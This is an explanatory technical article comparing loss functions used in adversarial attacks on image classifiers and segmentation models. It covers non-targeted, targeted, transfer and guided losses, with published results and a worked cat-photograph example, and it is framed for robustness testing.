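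The choice of loss hardly mattered under the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On six models, APGD's results with the three losses were never more than 0.8 points apart, and cross-entropy was the strongest on four. The norm may not be the reason, because none of the six models showed the kind of breakdown that separated the losses in the larger group. The result may only confirm that the three losses perform similarly when a model's gradients are usable.

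Cross-entropy did better than DLR on all nine tests of randomised defences, which add a random component so that the same image can get different answers on different runs. On one such model, cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 7.2%, and DLR reduced it to 12.6%. An input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes may cross back on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the predicted label has changed, so the error is more likely to persist. AutoAttack therefore uses cross-entropy alongside a targeted version of DLR.

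### Later comparisons

The margin loss has performed better relative to DLR on more recent models than on earlier ones. When Schwinn and colleagues ran APGD with three losses on their 19 models, the margin was the strongest on 12, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. The researchers had identified two of those last three models as having unusually large or small logits.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) tested 29 models from the top of a public robustness leaderboard. Under PGD, the margin loss gave lower robust accuracy than DLR on 28 of them, usually by less than one point. DLR gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by as much as 5.4 points, but cross-entropy was the stronger of the two on eight of the 11 ImageNet models. Cross-entropy spreads its gradient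 over many classes, which should weaken it most on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. The mismatch between cross-entropy and misclassification therefore does not predict the ranking on its own.

Xie and colleagues also proposed a fourth loss, the probability margin:

$$\text{PM} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$$

For the cat photograph, this loss is 0.256 − 0.696, or −0.440. Like the margin, it is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but because it uses probabilities, its gradient also depends on the other classes. It gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four losses on all 29 models under both PGD and APGD. It beat the best of the other three by at most about 0.3 points for most models on CIFAR-10, and typically by 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet.

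The probability margin has the scaling problem that DLR was designed to remove. Multiplying the cat logits by ten reduces the margin's slope on the dog logit from 0.37 to 0.00009. The 29 models are a weak test of this risk because they were leading defences based on adversarial training, and cross-entropy did not collapse on any of them. For a model with very large logits, DLR or a rescaled loss is safer.

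### Where attacked inputs end up

Non-targeted attacks tend to end in the class that was already the runner-up, which often resembles the true class. This happens partly because of the loss gradients. On the cat photograph, cross-entropy pushes dog up about twenty times as hard as ship, and dog's share of that push grows as its score rises. The margin loss pushes up only dog. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that models tend to label attacked images of cats as dogs, and that the two classes also lie close together in a model's internal features.

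Schwinn and colleagues attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 models with APGD and the non-targeted DLR loss, then counted which class the models assigned to each altered image. Most errors fell within a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, and the models mistook each class in a pair for the other. Other common pairs, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs, look less alike but often appear against similar backgrounds.

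The true class also affected whether an attack succeeded. Under attack, all 17 models classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and all 17 misclassified 2,471. Planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks were common among the images every model classified correctly, while birds, cats, deer and dogs were common among those every model misclassified. Similar models thus tend to fail on the same images and in the same direction, so testing several of them may reveal fewer new failures than the number of tests suggests.

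The largest count on ImageNet comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They started with 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly, made adversarial inputs on one model at a time, and recorded which of these inputs fooled another model. In 71.1% of the 289,244 successes, the wrong answer was among the five classes that the fooled model had ranked highest for the unaltered image. The true class ranks first, so these errors fell in just four of the 999 wrong classes for each image.

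The researchers also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check whether errors stayed within a broader category. The last column below shows the share of errors that would stay there if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Category | Classes | Errors that stayed in the category | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
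| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Relative to category size, the figures for felines and aircraft are more striking than the figure for canines. The effect almost disappears for mechanisms, probably because that category groups objects by function rather than appearance.

These numbers test non-targeted losses only indirectly, because each attack aimed at a selected class on the model that produced the input, and the count covers errors on other models. The budget was also large, at 38 out of 255 where 8 is common. The errors were near the true class even though the attacks aimed elsewhere, which suggests that the pattern depends on the fooled model as well as on the loss. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found the same tendency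 with non-targeted PGD, whose errors were more likely to stay within the same broad category. It concluded that such attacks were no better than unaltered images at exposing errors between categories.

A tester therefore needs to decide whether confusing two similar classes counts as a failure. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another deserves the same weight as misreading a road sign. If it doesn't, robust accuracy under a non-targeted loss can make a model look worse than it is, because many of the recorded failures are harmless. It can also hide serious failures, because the attack usually stops at the nearest wrong class and so doesn't show whether the same budget could have made the model classify a dog as a vehicle. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) proposes reporting accuracy together with the average severity of the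 mistakes, measured by distance in the class hierarchy. With few classes, a table of true classes against wrong predictions would serve a similar purpose.

The pull towards a few classes can also weaken an attack. If the attack can't reach the nearest rival class, a loss that keeps favouring that class will miss others that are easier to reach. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to counter this. Jitter rescales the logits to a fixed range, converts them to probabilities and adds random noise. The attack then maximises the Euclidean distance between these noisy probabilities and the correct answer, which has probability 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The noise changes at each step, so the attack explores more directions.

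Jitter gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on all 19 models. Compared with the best of those three losses, it lowered accuracy by a further 13.8 points on the Jin and Rinard model, 2.3 points on one by Ding and colleagues, and at most 1.4 points on the rest. On the Ding model, Jitter reached clearly more destination classes than DLR. The researchers tuned the amount of noise for each model on 100 images, an advantage the other losses did not have. But even with twice as many iterations and five restarts, DLR did worse than a single ordinary run of Jitter on every model.

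### Losses for segmentation

In segmentation, a single perturbation affects the classification of thousands of pixels. The obvious non-targeted loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels, but an attack can keep increasing it on pixels that are already misclassified without causing new errors. This problem does not arise when an image has a single label.

Suppose that, partway through an attack, pixel A is misclassified and pixel B is still classified correctly. The true class has a probability $p_y$ of 0.05 at A and 0.70 at B. The slope of cross-entropy on the true logit is $-(1 - p_y)$, which is −0.95 at A and −0.30 at B, so the gradient is about three times as large at the pixel that is already misclassified. If the next step could either lower A's probability to 0.01 or lower B's to 0.40 and change its label, the first option would raise the total cross-entropy by 1.61 and the second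 by only 0.56. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore favors the first option, even though it doesn't cause any more pixels to be misclassified.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *SegPGD*. Their attack sorts the pixels into correct and incorrect ones at every round and weights the two groups differently:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[(1 - \lambda)\sum_{\text{correct}} \text{CE}_j + \lambda \sum_{\text{wrong}} \text{CE}_j\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

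Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current round and $T$ is the total number of rounds. In the first round $\lambda$ is zero, so only pixels that are still classified correctly contribute to the loss. With 20 rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.25 in round 11, and the weighted slopes at A and B are nearly equal in size, at 0.24 and 0.23. By the last round, correct and wrong pixels have almost the same weight. The attack increases the weight on wrong pixels because nothing in the loss would otherwise keep them wrong, and later changes to the image could restore their correct labels.

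*CosPGD*, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), replaces the division into correct and wrong pixels with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If pixel B has probabilities of 0.70 for the true class and 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01 for the others, its weight is 0.94. If pixel A has 0.05 for the true class and 0.93, 0.01 and 0.01 for the others, its weight is 0.05. A pixel loses influence gradually as its prediction moves away from the correct answer, and the attack needs no schedule.

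The Houdini loss has a similar property when an attacker applies it to each pixel separately. Its slope depends on the normal density at the gap between the two scores, and this density is about 0.24 for B and 0.006 for A. This may help explain Houdini's advantage over the training loss in the non-targeted segmentation test, although Cisse and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

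## Targeted losses

To find out whether a given perturbation budget is enough to make the model label the cat photograph "ship", a tester has to choose "ship" as the target class and optimise a loss for it. The success of such an attack depends heavily on the target class.

### Targeted versions of the three losses

Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR each have a targeted form. For a true class $y$ and a target class $t$, these are

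$$\text{CE}_t = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{Margin}_t = \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$$

$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_4}$ is the fourth-highest logit. The attack lowers the first two and raises the third. On the cat photograph, with logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, they start at these values:

| Target | Probability | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
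|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.256 | 1.36 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Truck | 0.035 | 3.36 | 3 | −0.86 |
| Ship | 0.013 | 4.36 | 4 | −1.14 |

The cross-entropy for "ship" is exactly 3 higher than for "dog", because the sum over all classes is the same for every target and the two logits differ by 3. For the same photograph and model, one targeted attack is therefore fairly easy and two are much harder.

Lowering targeted cross-entropy raises the target class's score and lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's probability. If the target is "ship", cat gets about 71% of the downward push and dog 26%. The margin loss raises ship's score and lowers only the highest-scoring other class, so it switches from lowering cat to lowering dog if dog overtakes cat.

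Targeted DLR, which Croce and Hein introduced with the ordinary version, compares the target only with the true class. Suppose an attack on an image of a cat targets "ship" and reaches logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for truck and 2.5 for ship. Targeted DLR is positive because ship's logit is higher than cat's, but the model predicts "dog". The targeted margin is still 0.5, which correctly shows that the attack has not reached its target. Targeted DLR therefore suits tests in which any wrong answer counts as a success. AutoAttack uses it this way with nine target classes, which cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

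The denominator averages the third- and fourth-largest logits to keep the loss from becoming constant. If an attack aimed at "truck", the third-ranked class, used the ordinary DLR denominator, the loss would divide cat's lead over truck by itself and always equal −1. Because it uses the fourth logit, targeted DLR needs at least four classes. Like the ordinary version, it does not change when all the logits grow by the same factor.

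### Choosing the target

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distinguish three ways to choose the target class. In the average case, the tester picks a wrong class at random. In the other two, the tester attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest one to reach (best case) or the hardest (worst case). On ImageNet, they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly chosen targets per image. They regard a non-targeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of finding the best case.

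Attacking every class takes a lot of computation, so testers often choose targets from the model's ranking of classes for the unaltered image. They use the second-ranked class as an estimate of the easiest target and the lowest-ranked class as an estimate of the hardest. The lowest-ranked class also tends to look very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a more serious error than confusing two breeds of dog. Both estimates are approximate because a low-ranked class may respond unusually strongly to changes in the pixels.

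The choice of target can change which loss performs better. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested transfer with targets at different positions in the ranking, comparing cross-entropy with a simpler loss that only raises the target's logit. The table gives the percentage of adversarial inputs that the victim model classified as the target.

| Rank of the target | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1000th |
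|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Logit loss | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |

A tester who tried only runner-up targets would conclude that cross-entropy was the better loss, although it succeeds less than half as often on the least likely class. A random ImageNet target ranks about 500th on average, so it is a harder test than the runner-up, but the tester learns little from it about the extremes. If a particular confusion would be dangerous, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, the tester should target that class whatever its rank.

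### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner also ran the best-known comparison of targeted losses. They did not fix a perturbation budget. Their attack looked for the smallest change that would produce the target label, by minimising

$$D(x, x + \delta) + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

Here $D$ is the size of the change, $f$ is the targeted loss and $c$ sets the balance between them. Each $f$ is meant to be zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target label. The main results come from 1,000 random cases on an undefended MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy. For each case, the attack tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 gradient steps with each.

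The table shows the mean Euclidean size of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the share of cases in which the attack reached its target. These figures are for the version of the attack that expresses each pixel as a function of an unrestricted variable, which keeps the pixel's value valid.

| Objective | Random target: change | Success | Hardest target: change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
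| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| $f_2$: probability margin | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| $f_3$: smoothed probability margin | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| $f_4$: target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| $f_5$: logarithm of target probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| $f_6$: logit margin | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| $f_7$: smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

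The probability margin has the smallest average change, but that average leaves out the 56% of random targets it never reached, which were probably the harder ones. Among the objectives that reached every target, the logit margin needed the smallest average change. Cross-entropy also reached every target, with changes only 25 to 29% larger than the logit margin's, so Carlini and Wagner's results don't support their description of it as the worst of the seven objectives.

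They attribute the differences to the constant $c$. If $c$ is too small, the attack never leaves the original image. If $c$ is too large, the first steps reduce $f$ as fast as possible regardless of the size of the change, which leads to a poor solution. A single value of $c$ works well only if the two terms stay in balance throughout the search.

Losses that are linear in the target's probability upset this balance. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, so its probability stays nearly flat at first, then climbs steeply. If the target starts 14 logits behind, its probability initially changes by about 0.0000008 per logit, compared with 0.25 when the probability reaches one half. A constant large enough to start the attack is about 300,000 times too large near the end. For $f_4$, the constants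 that worked averaged about a million. The logit margin's slope stays the same throughout, so one constant can work for the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit the usual formula. The slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. Cross-entropy is therefore steepest at the start, where their argument requires it to be nearly flat.

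Two of the paper's formulas also seem to contain errors. The paper gives $f_1$ as 1 minus the targeted cross-entropy. For the target "dog" on the unaltered cat photograph, this is 1 − 1.36, or −0.36, which would count as a success although the model answers "cat". Minimising it would also make the target less likely. The formula for $f_5$ is $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, which is undefined because a probability cannot exceed 1. A workable version is $-\log(2p_t)$, which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. This differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so it should have given almost the same results as $f_1$, but the average changes were 3.58 and 4.35. At least one of the two objectives must therefore have differed from its natural reading, which makes this table weak evidence against cross-entropy.

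The evidence against probability margins is stronger, but it applies mainly to attacks that minimise the size of the change. PGD with a fixed budget has no distance term and no $c$ to balance. This may be why Xie and colleagues got their best results from a non-targeted probability margin in the tests described earlier.

### Attacking every class in turn

A series of targeted attacks can find errors that a non-targeted attack misses, even when any wrong answer counts. Suppose a model has three classes and an attacker can change a single input value by $\delta$, anywhere between −1 and 1. The wrong classes trail the true one, cat, as follows:

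$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -1 + 0.8\delta, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -1 - 1.2\delta$$

Increasing $\delta$ favours dog, but dog still trails the true class by 0.2 at $\delta = 1$. Decreasing it favours truck, which leads the true class by 0.2 at $\delta = -1$. The non-targeted margin is the larger of the two differences, so it rises in both directions from zero. An attack that maximises this margin succeeds only if it starts to the left of zero, because from the right it climbs towards dog. With two random starts, the chance of success is 75%. Running two targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, always succeeds, because the attack on truck moves left from any starting point.

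Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an example of this shape to motivate their MultiTargeted attack. Like BETA, the attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, using PGD to maximize $z_t - z_y$. They prove that for a linear model and a convex budget, which the usual norms give, one run per wrong class always finds an error if one exists within the budget. This is because each logit difference is linear, so PGD can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Cross-entropy and the non-targeted margin can have several local maxima even on a linear model.

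On a million randomly generated linear classifiers with three classes, PGD with two random starts found an error 96.16% of the time when one was possible. The rate was 100% if both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39% if only one was. The lower rate is especially relevant to robust models, since a good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, but adversarial training tends to make a network nearly linear around each image. Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks on three adversarially trained models, giving each attack the same number of gradient computations per image.

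| Model | Gradient computations | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted's gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but better tuning can't explain them, because the researchers tuned ordinary PGD for each model and kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. On four CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted with one start per class was stronger than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. On one MNIST model, ordinary PGD did better. That model is far from linear around its images, so 1,800 starts on one loss worked better than 200 starts on each of nine losses. MultiTargeted was stronger on a smaller MNIST model that is closer to linear.

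On ImageNet, a network with extra "denoising" blocks looked more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable wrong classes, which would make ordinary PGD more likely to miss them.

The computation needed to try every class grows with the number of classes. With 200 steps and 20 starts per target, nine targets require 36,000 gradient computations per image, and ImageNet's 999 would require about 4 million. MultiTargeted can reduce this number by attacking only the wrong classes with the highest scores. Attacking the top two was enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation on all three ImageNet models and three of the four CIFAR-10 models.

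Targeted attacks can also reveal that a defence works only against a particular loss. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that models trained with a high softmax temperature resist non-targeted PGD well but are vulnerable to targeted attacks. Training at a high temperature divides the logits by a large constant before computing probabilities. The paper attributes the vulnerability to the non-targeted gradient moving towards all the wrong classes at once, which a targeted gradient does not have to do. In the same paper, combining adversarial training with a temperature of 70 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 42.6% to 49.2%. A tester would need to check such a gain with a targeted attack before crediting it to the model.

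### Targeted losses for transfer

An attack that works on the model used to build it may fail on others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterative non-targeted attack fooled its source model, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same adversarial images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the second model has to assign the image to the attacker's chosen class, not just any wrong class.

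An attacker who wants transfer therefore has to keep optimizing the adversarial example after the source model predicts the target label. Targeted cross-entropy makes this difficult because its slope with respect to the target's logit has size $1 - p_t$, which shrinks as the target's probability $p_t$ rises. The size is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, $-z_t$, whose slope is always −1.

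They tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16 out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim model assigned to the target class after 20 and 300 attack steps.

| Source → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit, 20 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
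| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |

The logit loss leads by about 2 points after 20 steps and 30 points after 300 when attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Earlier work typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, so it missed most of this difference. The choice of models matters as much as the choice of loss, since even attacks that use the logit loss rarely transfer to Inception-v3.

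Zhao and colleagues attribute the stall to the shrinking gradient, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their attacks use only the gradient's sign. The gradient's size matters only if numerical rounding interferes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines such rounding errors in cross-entropy, including the stage before the target class becomes the top prediction.

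The two losses also point in different directions. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by $1 - p_t$ gives

$$-\nabla z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla z_i$$

The first term is the gradient of the logit loss. The second uses part of the perturbation budget to lower the logits of classes that still compete with the target on the source model. That part of the budget may be wasted, because the main competitors on the victim model may be different classes. Zhao and colleagues also found that Carlini and Wagner's logit margin loss transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss. This fits the explanation, although the margin loss can also stop widening the target's lead once it reaches a set size.

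The logit loss ignores the other classes. If the ship logit rises from 0 to 5 while the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the loss improves by 5 but the model still predicts "cat". The loss is therefore not consistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues require. An attacker with white-box access to the victim model has good reason to prefer the margin, which is negative only when the target class has the highest logit.

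Po+Trip, an earlier remedy for the fading gradient, used a distance whose gradient grows as the attack approaches the target, and added a term that pushes the image away from its true class. In one test, Zhao and colleagues built adversarial inputs on several models at once and tried them on a model of similar design. After 20 steps, Po+Trip's average success rate was 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 steps, the rates were 84.4% for Po+Trip, 87.7% for cross-entropy and 88.1% for the logit loss. The losses are hard to tell apart in such an easy test, and stopping after 20 steps wrongly ranks Po+Trip above cross-entropy.

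They also tested the images on the 2020 version of Google's commercial image-recognition service. The service included the target among its labels for 18 of 100 images made with the logit loss and 7 of 100 made with cross-entropy, but the correct label was missing for 51 images with either loss.

More recent work still runs targeted attacks for more steps than non-targeted ones. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for non-targeted ones. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes another fix for cross-entropy, dividing the logits by a temperature so that the loss saturates later. With two classes and a target logit 10 higher than the other, $1 - p_t$ is about 0.00005. Dividing the logits by 5 raises it to 0.12. The targeted loss that Li and colleagues use in *AIM* matches the logits of a guiding image, so it specifies scores for the other classes as well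 as the target.

It may be possible to reduce cross-entropy's disadvantage without replacing it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a fine-tuning stage to existing attacks and averages the results along the way. This raised cross-entropy's targeted success from 30.5% to 60.2% when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, close to the 62.7% that Zhao and colleagues got from the logit loss alone. Fine-tuning also raised the logit loss's success by about ten points when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, so the better loss still had some value. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) also reports weaker transfer when cross-entropy replaces a logit loss, in attacks on models that recognise objects in remote-sensing images.

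### Fixing a target during the attack

A targeted loss can also speed up a non-targeted attack. Some black-box attacks use the model's probabilities but not its gradients. They try a random change to the image and keep it if the loss improves. With non-targeted cross-entropy, the attack keeps any change that lowers the true class's probability, no matter which other class becomes more likely.

On the cat photograph, one change might move 0.06 of probability from cat to ship, and another might move 0.05 from cat to dog. Cross-entropy favours the first, which leaves cat 0.38 ahead of dog, although the second would bring the model closer to an error by reducing that lead to 0.34. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call the resulting lack of direction "class drift". To fix it, they run the non-targeted attack briefly, note the leading wrong class and target that class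 from then on, while still counting any wrong answer as a success.

The test used ResNet-50 and the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the attack could query the model up to 15,000 times per image.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, non-targeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy, target fixed early | 98.0% | 1,791 |
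| Cross-entropy, target known in advance | 99.0% | 1,865 |
| Margin, non-targeted | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin, target fixed early | 98.7% | 1,583 |

The target in the third row is the class that an earlier non-targeted run with the same random seed reached. Fixing a target early gives nearly all the benefit of knowing it in advance, but the margin loss does equally well without a fixed target because it uses the strongest competing class at every step. The small differences among the last four rows are not reliable. The main tests used 100 images per model, which cannot produce a rate of 98.7%, so the rows may come from different samples.

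The choice of target class strongly affects the success rate. In tests limited to 10,000 iterations, targeting a random wrong class reduced the Square Attack's success from 81% to 53%. Targeting the class ranked second on the unaltered image succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 99% when the target was chosen after five non-targeted steps.

Most of the gain across five undefended ImageNet classifiers came from ResNet-50. The method did not improve Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from its queries. It also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models, where the attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed.

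An attacker who can see a model's probabilities can compute the margin without its logits, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. For the cat photograph, $\log 0.696 - \log 0.256$ is 1, which is cat's lead over dog in logits. Tariolle and Yger's argument that their method is useful when the logits are unavailable therefore doesn't apply if the model returns probabilities. Fixing a target is more useful when an existing attack accepts only a probability-based loss, or when the model returns only a ranking of classes, although none of these tests covered the ranking case.

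## Guided losses and how to write one

A tester who wants to know whether a model could mistake a cat for a vehicle needs a loss that is low when the model predicts any type of vehicle. Wiyatno and Xu compare guided losses to this kind of misclassification, where any class in a set will do. To define guided losses, let $a$ be a number that is computed from the model's output and varies smoothly with it. The attack minimises one of the following losses.

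| Aim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Raise the attribute as far as possible | $-a$ |
| Raise it past a threshold $\tau$ | $\max(0,\; \tau - a)$ |
| Keep it between $l$ and $u$ | $\max(0,\; l - a) + \max(0,\; a - u)$ |
| Move the output into a set $S$ | $-\log P_S$, where $P_S$ is the model's total probability for $S$ |

Replacing $a$ with $-a$ gives the versions that lower an attribute.

### Attribute, direction, scale and stopping point

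The first step in writing a guided loss is to choose an attribute, which should change whenever the failure gets closer. If the failure is "the model predicts a vehicle", the summed probability of the vehicle classes is a reasonable choice. The probability of "cat" is a poor one, because it also falls when the probability of "dog" rises. A tester can check an attribute before running any attack by computing it on outputs that meet the failure criterion and on outputs that don't. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the attribute is a weak guide. The attribute also needs a useful gradient. The number of vehicles among the model's top two labels changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

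The next choice is whether to push the attribute in a direction, past a threshold or into a range. A direction suits a failure that gets worse the further the attribute moves. A threshold suits a test with a fixed limit, since pushing the attribute beyond that limit wastes part of the perturbation budget. A range is useful when an extreme output would give the attack away. In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) imagine a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment might move a patient from "very high" to "moderate", which is less conspicuous than "no risk".

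The scale of the logits affects the size of the gradient. On the cat photograph, the summed vehicle probability has a slope of 0.033 with respect to the truck logit, and its logarithm has a slope of 0.696. With all the logits multiplied by ten, the slopes are about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ and 1. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the gradient's direction, so PGD takes the same step on a single image unless rounding interferes. The difference matters more when a loss adds up many images or pixels that share one perturbation. Plain probability then gives almost no weight to the outputs furthest from failing, while the logarithm still gives them weight.

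Finally, the tester has to decide when to stop. Stopping at the first success saves computation, but a result that barely meets the criterion may not hold against a randomised defence or transfer to another model, so in those cases it makes sense to continue. When many outputs share a perturbation, a threshold loss drops the outputs that have already failed and leaves more of the budget for the rest, though later steps may undo those failures.

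### A set of acceptable wrong classes

The simplest guided loss for a classifier is

$$L_S = -\log \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

For the cat photograph and $S = \{\text{truck}, \text{ship}\}$, the summed probability is 0.047 and the loss is 3.05. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_S = \sum_{i \notin S} p_i\,\nabla z_i \;-\; (1 - P_S)\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{P_S}\,\nabla z_i$$

The attack lowers the logit of every class outside $S$ in proportion to that class's probability, and raises the logit of each class inside $S$ in proportion to its share of the set's probability. The table shows the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. A negative slope means the attack raises that logit.

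| Set | Loss | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, ship | 3.05 | 0.696 | 0.256 | −0.696 | −0.256 |
| Ship | 4.36 | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | −0.987 |
| Dog, truck, ship | 1.19 | 0.696 | −0.588 | −0.080 | −0.029 |

When the set is the two vehicles, truck and ship, the attack pushes truck's logit up 2.7 times as hard as ship's, because truck's logit starts one higher. It also pushes dog's logit down, whereas non-targeted cross-entropy would push it up.

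If $S$ contains a single class $t$, the sum has one term and the loss is $-\log p_t$, which is targeted cross-entropy. If $S$ contains every wrong class, the summed probability is $1 - p_y$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla L_S = -\frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}\,\nabla \text{CE}$$

The fraction is positive, so lowering this loss moves the image in the same direction as raising cross-entropy, and only the size of the gradient differs. When the model is very confident, the slope of cross-entropy on the true logit shrinks towards zero, while the slope of $L_S$ approaches 1. The set loss can therefore avoid the vanishing gradients that made PGD fail on some models, but only if the code computes it from the logits, because computing $\log(1 - p_y)$ directly fails once $p_y$ rounds to 1.

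The summed probability doesn't match the success criterion exactly. If an attack reaches probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.07 for dog, 0.30 for truck and 0.28 for ship, the vehicles together have 0.58, but the model still predicts cat. With $m$ classes in the set, success is guaranteed only when the summed probability exceeds $m/(m+1)$, because the most probable class in the set must then have a higher probability than any class outside it. This threshold is 0.67 for two classes and 0.98 for the 43 wheeled vehicles on ImageNet.

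A margin between groups removes this mismatch:

$$\max_{i \notin S} z_i - \max_{i \in S} z_i$$

It equals 3 on the cat photograph and is negative exactly when the model's answer is in $S$. However, it pushes up only the highest-scoring class in $S$, so like the non-targeted margin it can steer the attack towards a class it cannot reach. The summed loss can do the same, though less abruptly. For a small set, a separate targeted attack for each member is safer.

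### Errors between groups of classes

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* uses the term "hierarchical adversarial example" for an input that is misclassified into a different broad category from the true one. A set loss is a natural way to find such inputs, with $S$ containing every class outside the true category.

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* chooses which wrong classes to use by their distance from the true class in a tree of categories. One of its attacks uses the classes up to a set distance away, and another uses those at or beyond that distance. A further attack represents each branch of the tree by the highest logit among its classes, and its loss approximates cross-entropy over the branches. This resembles the margin between groups, since a branch with one high logit counts for more than a branch with many low ones.

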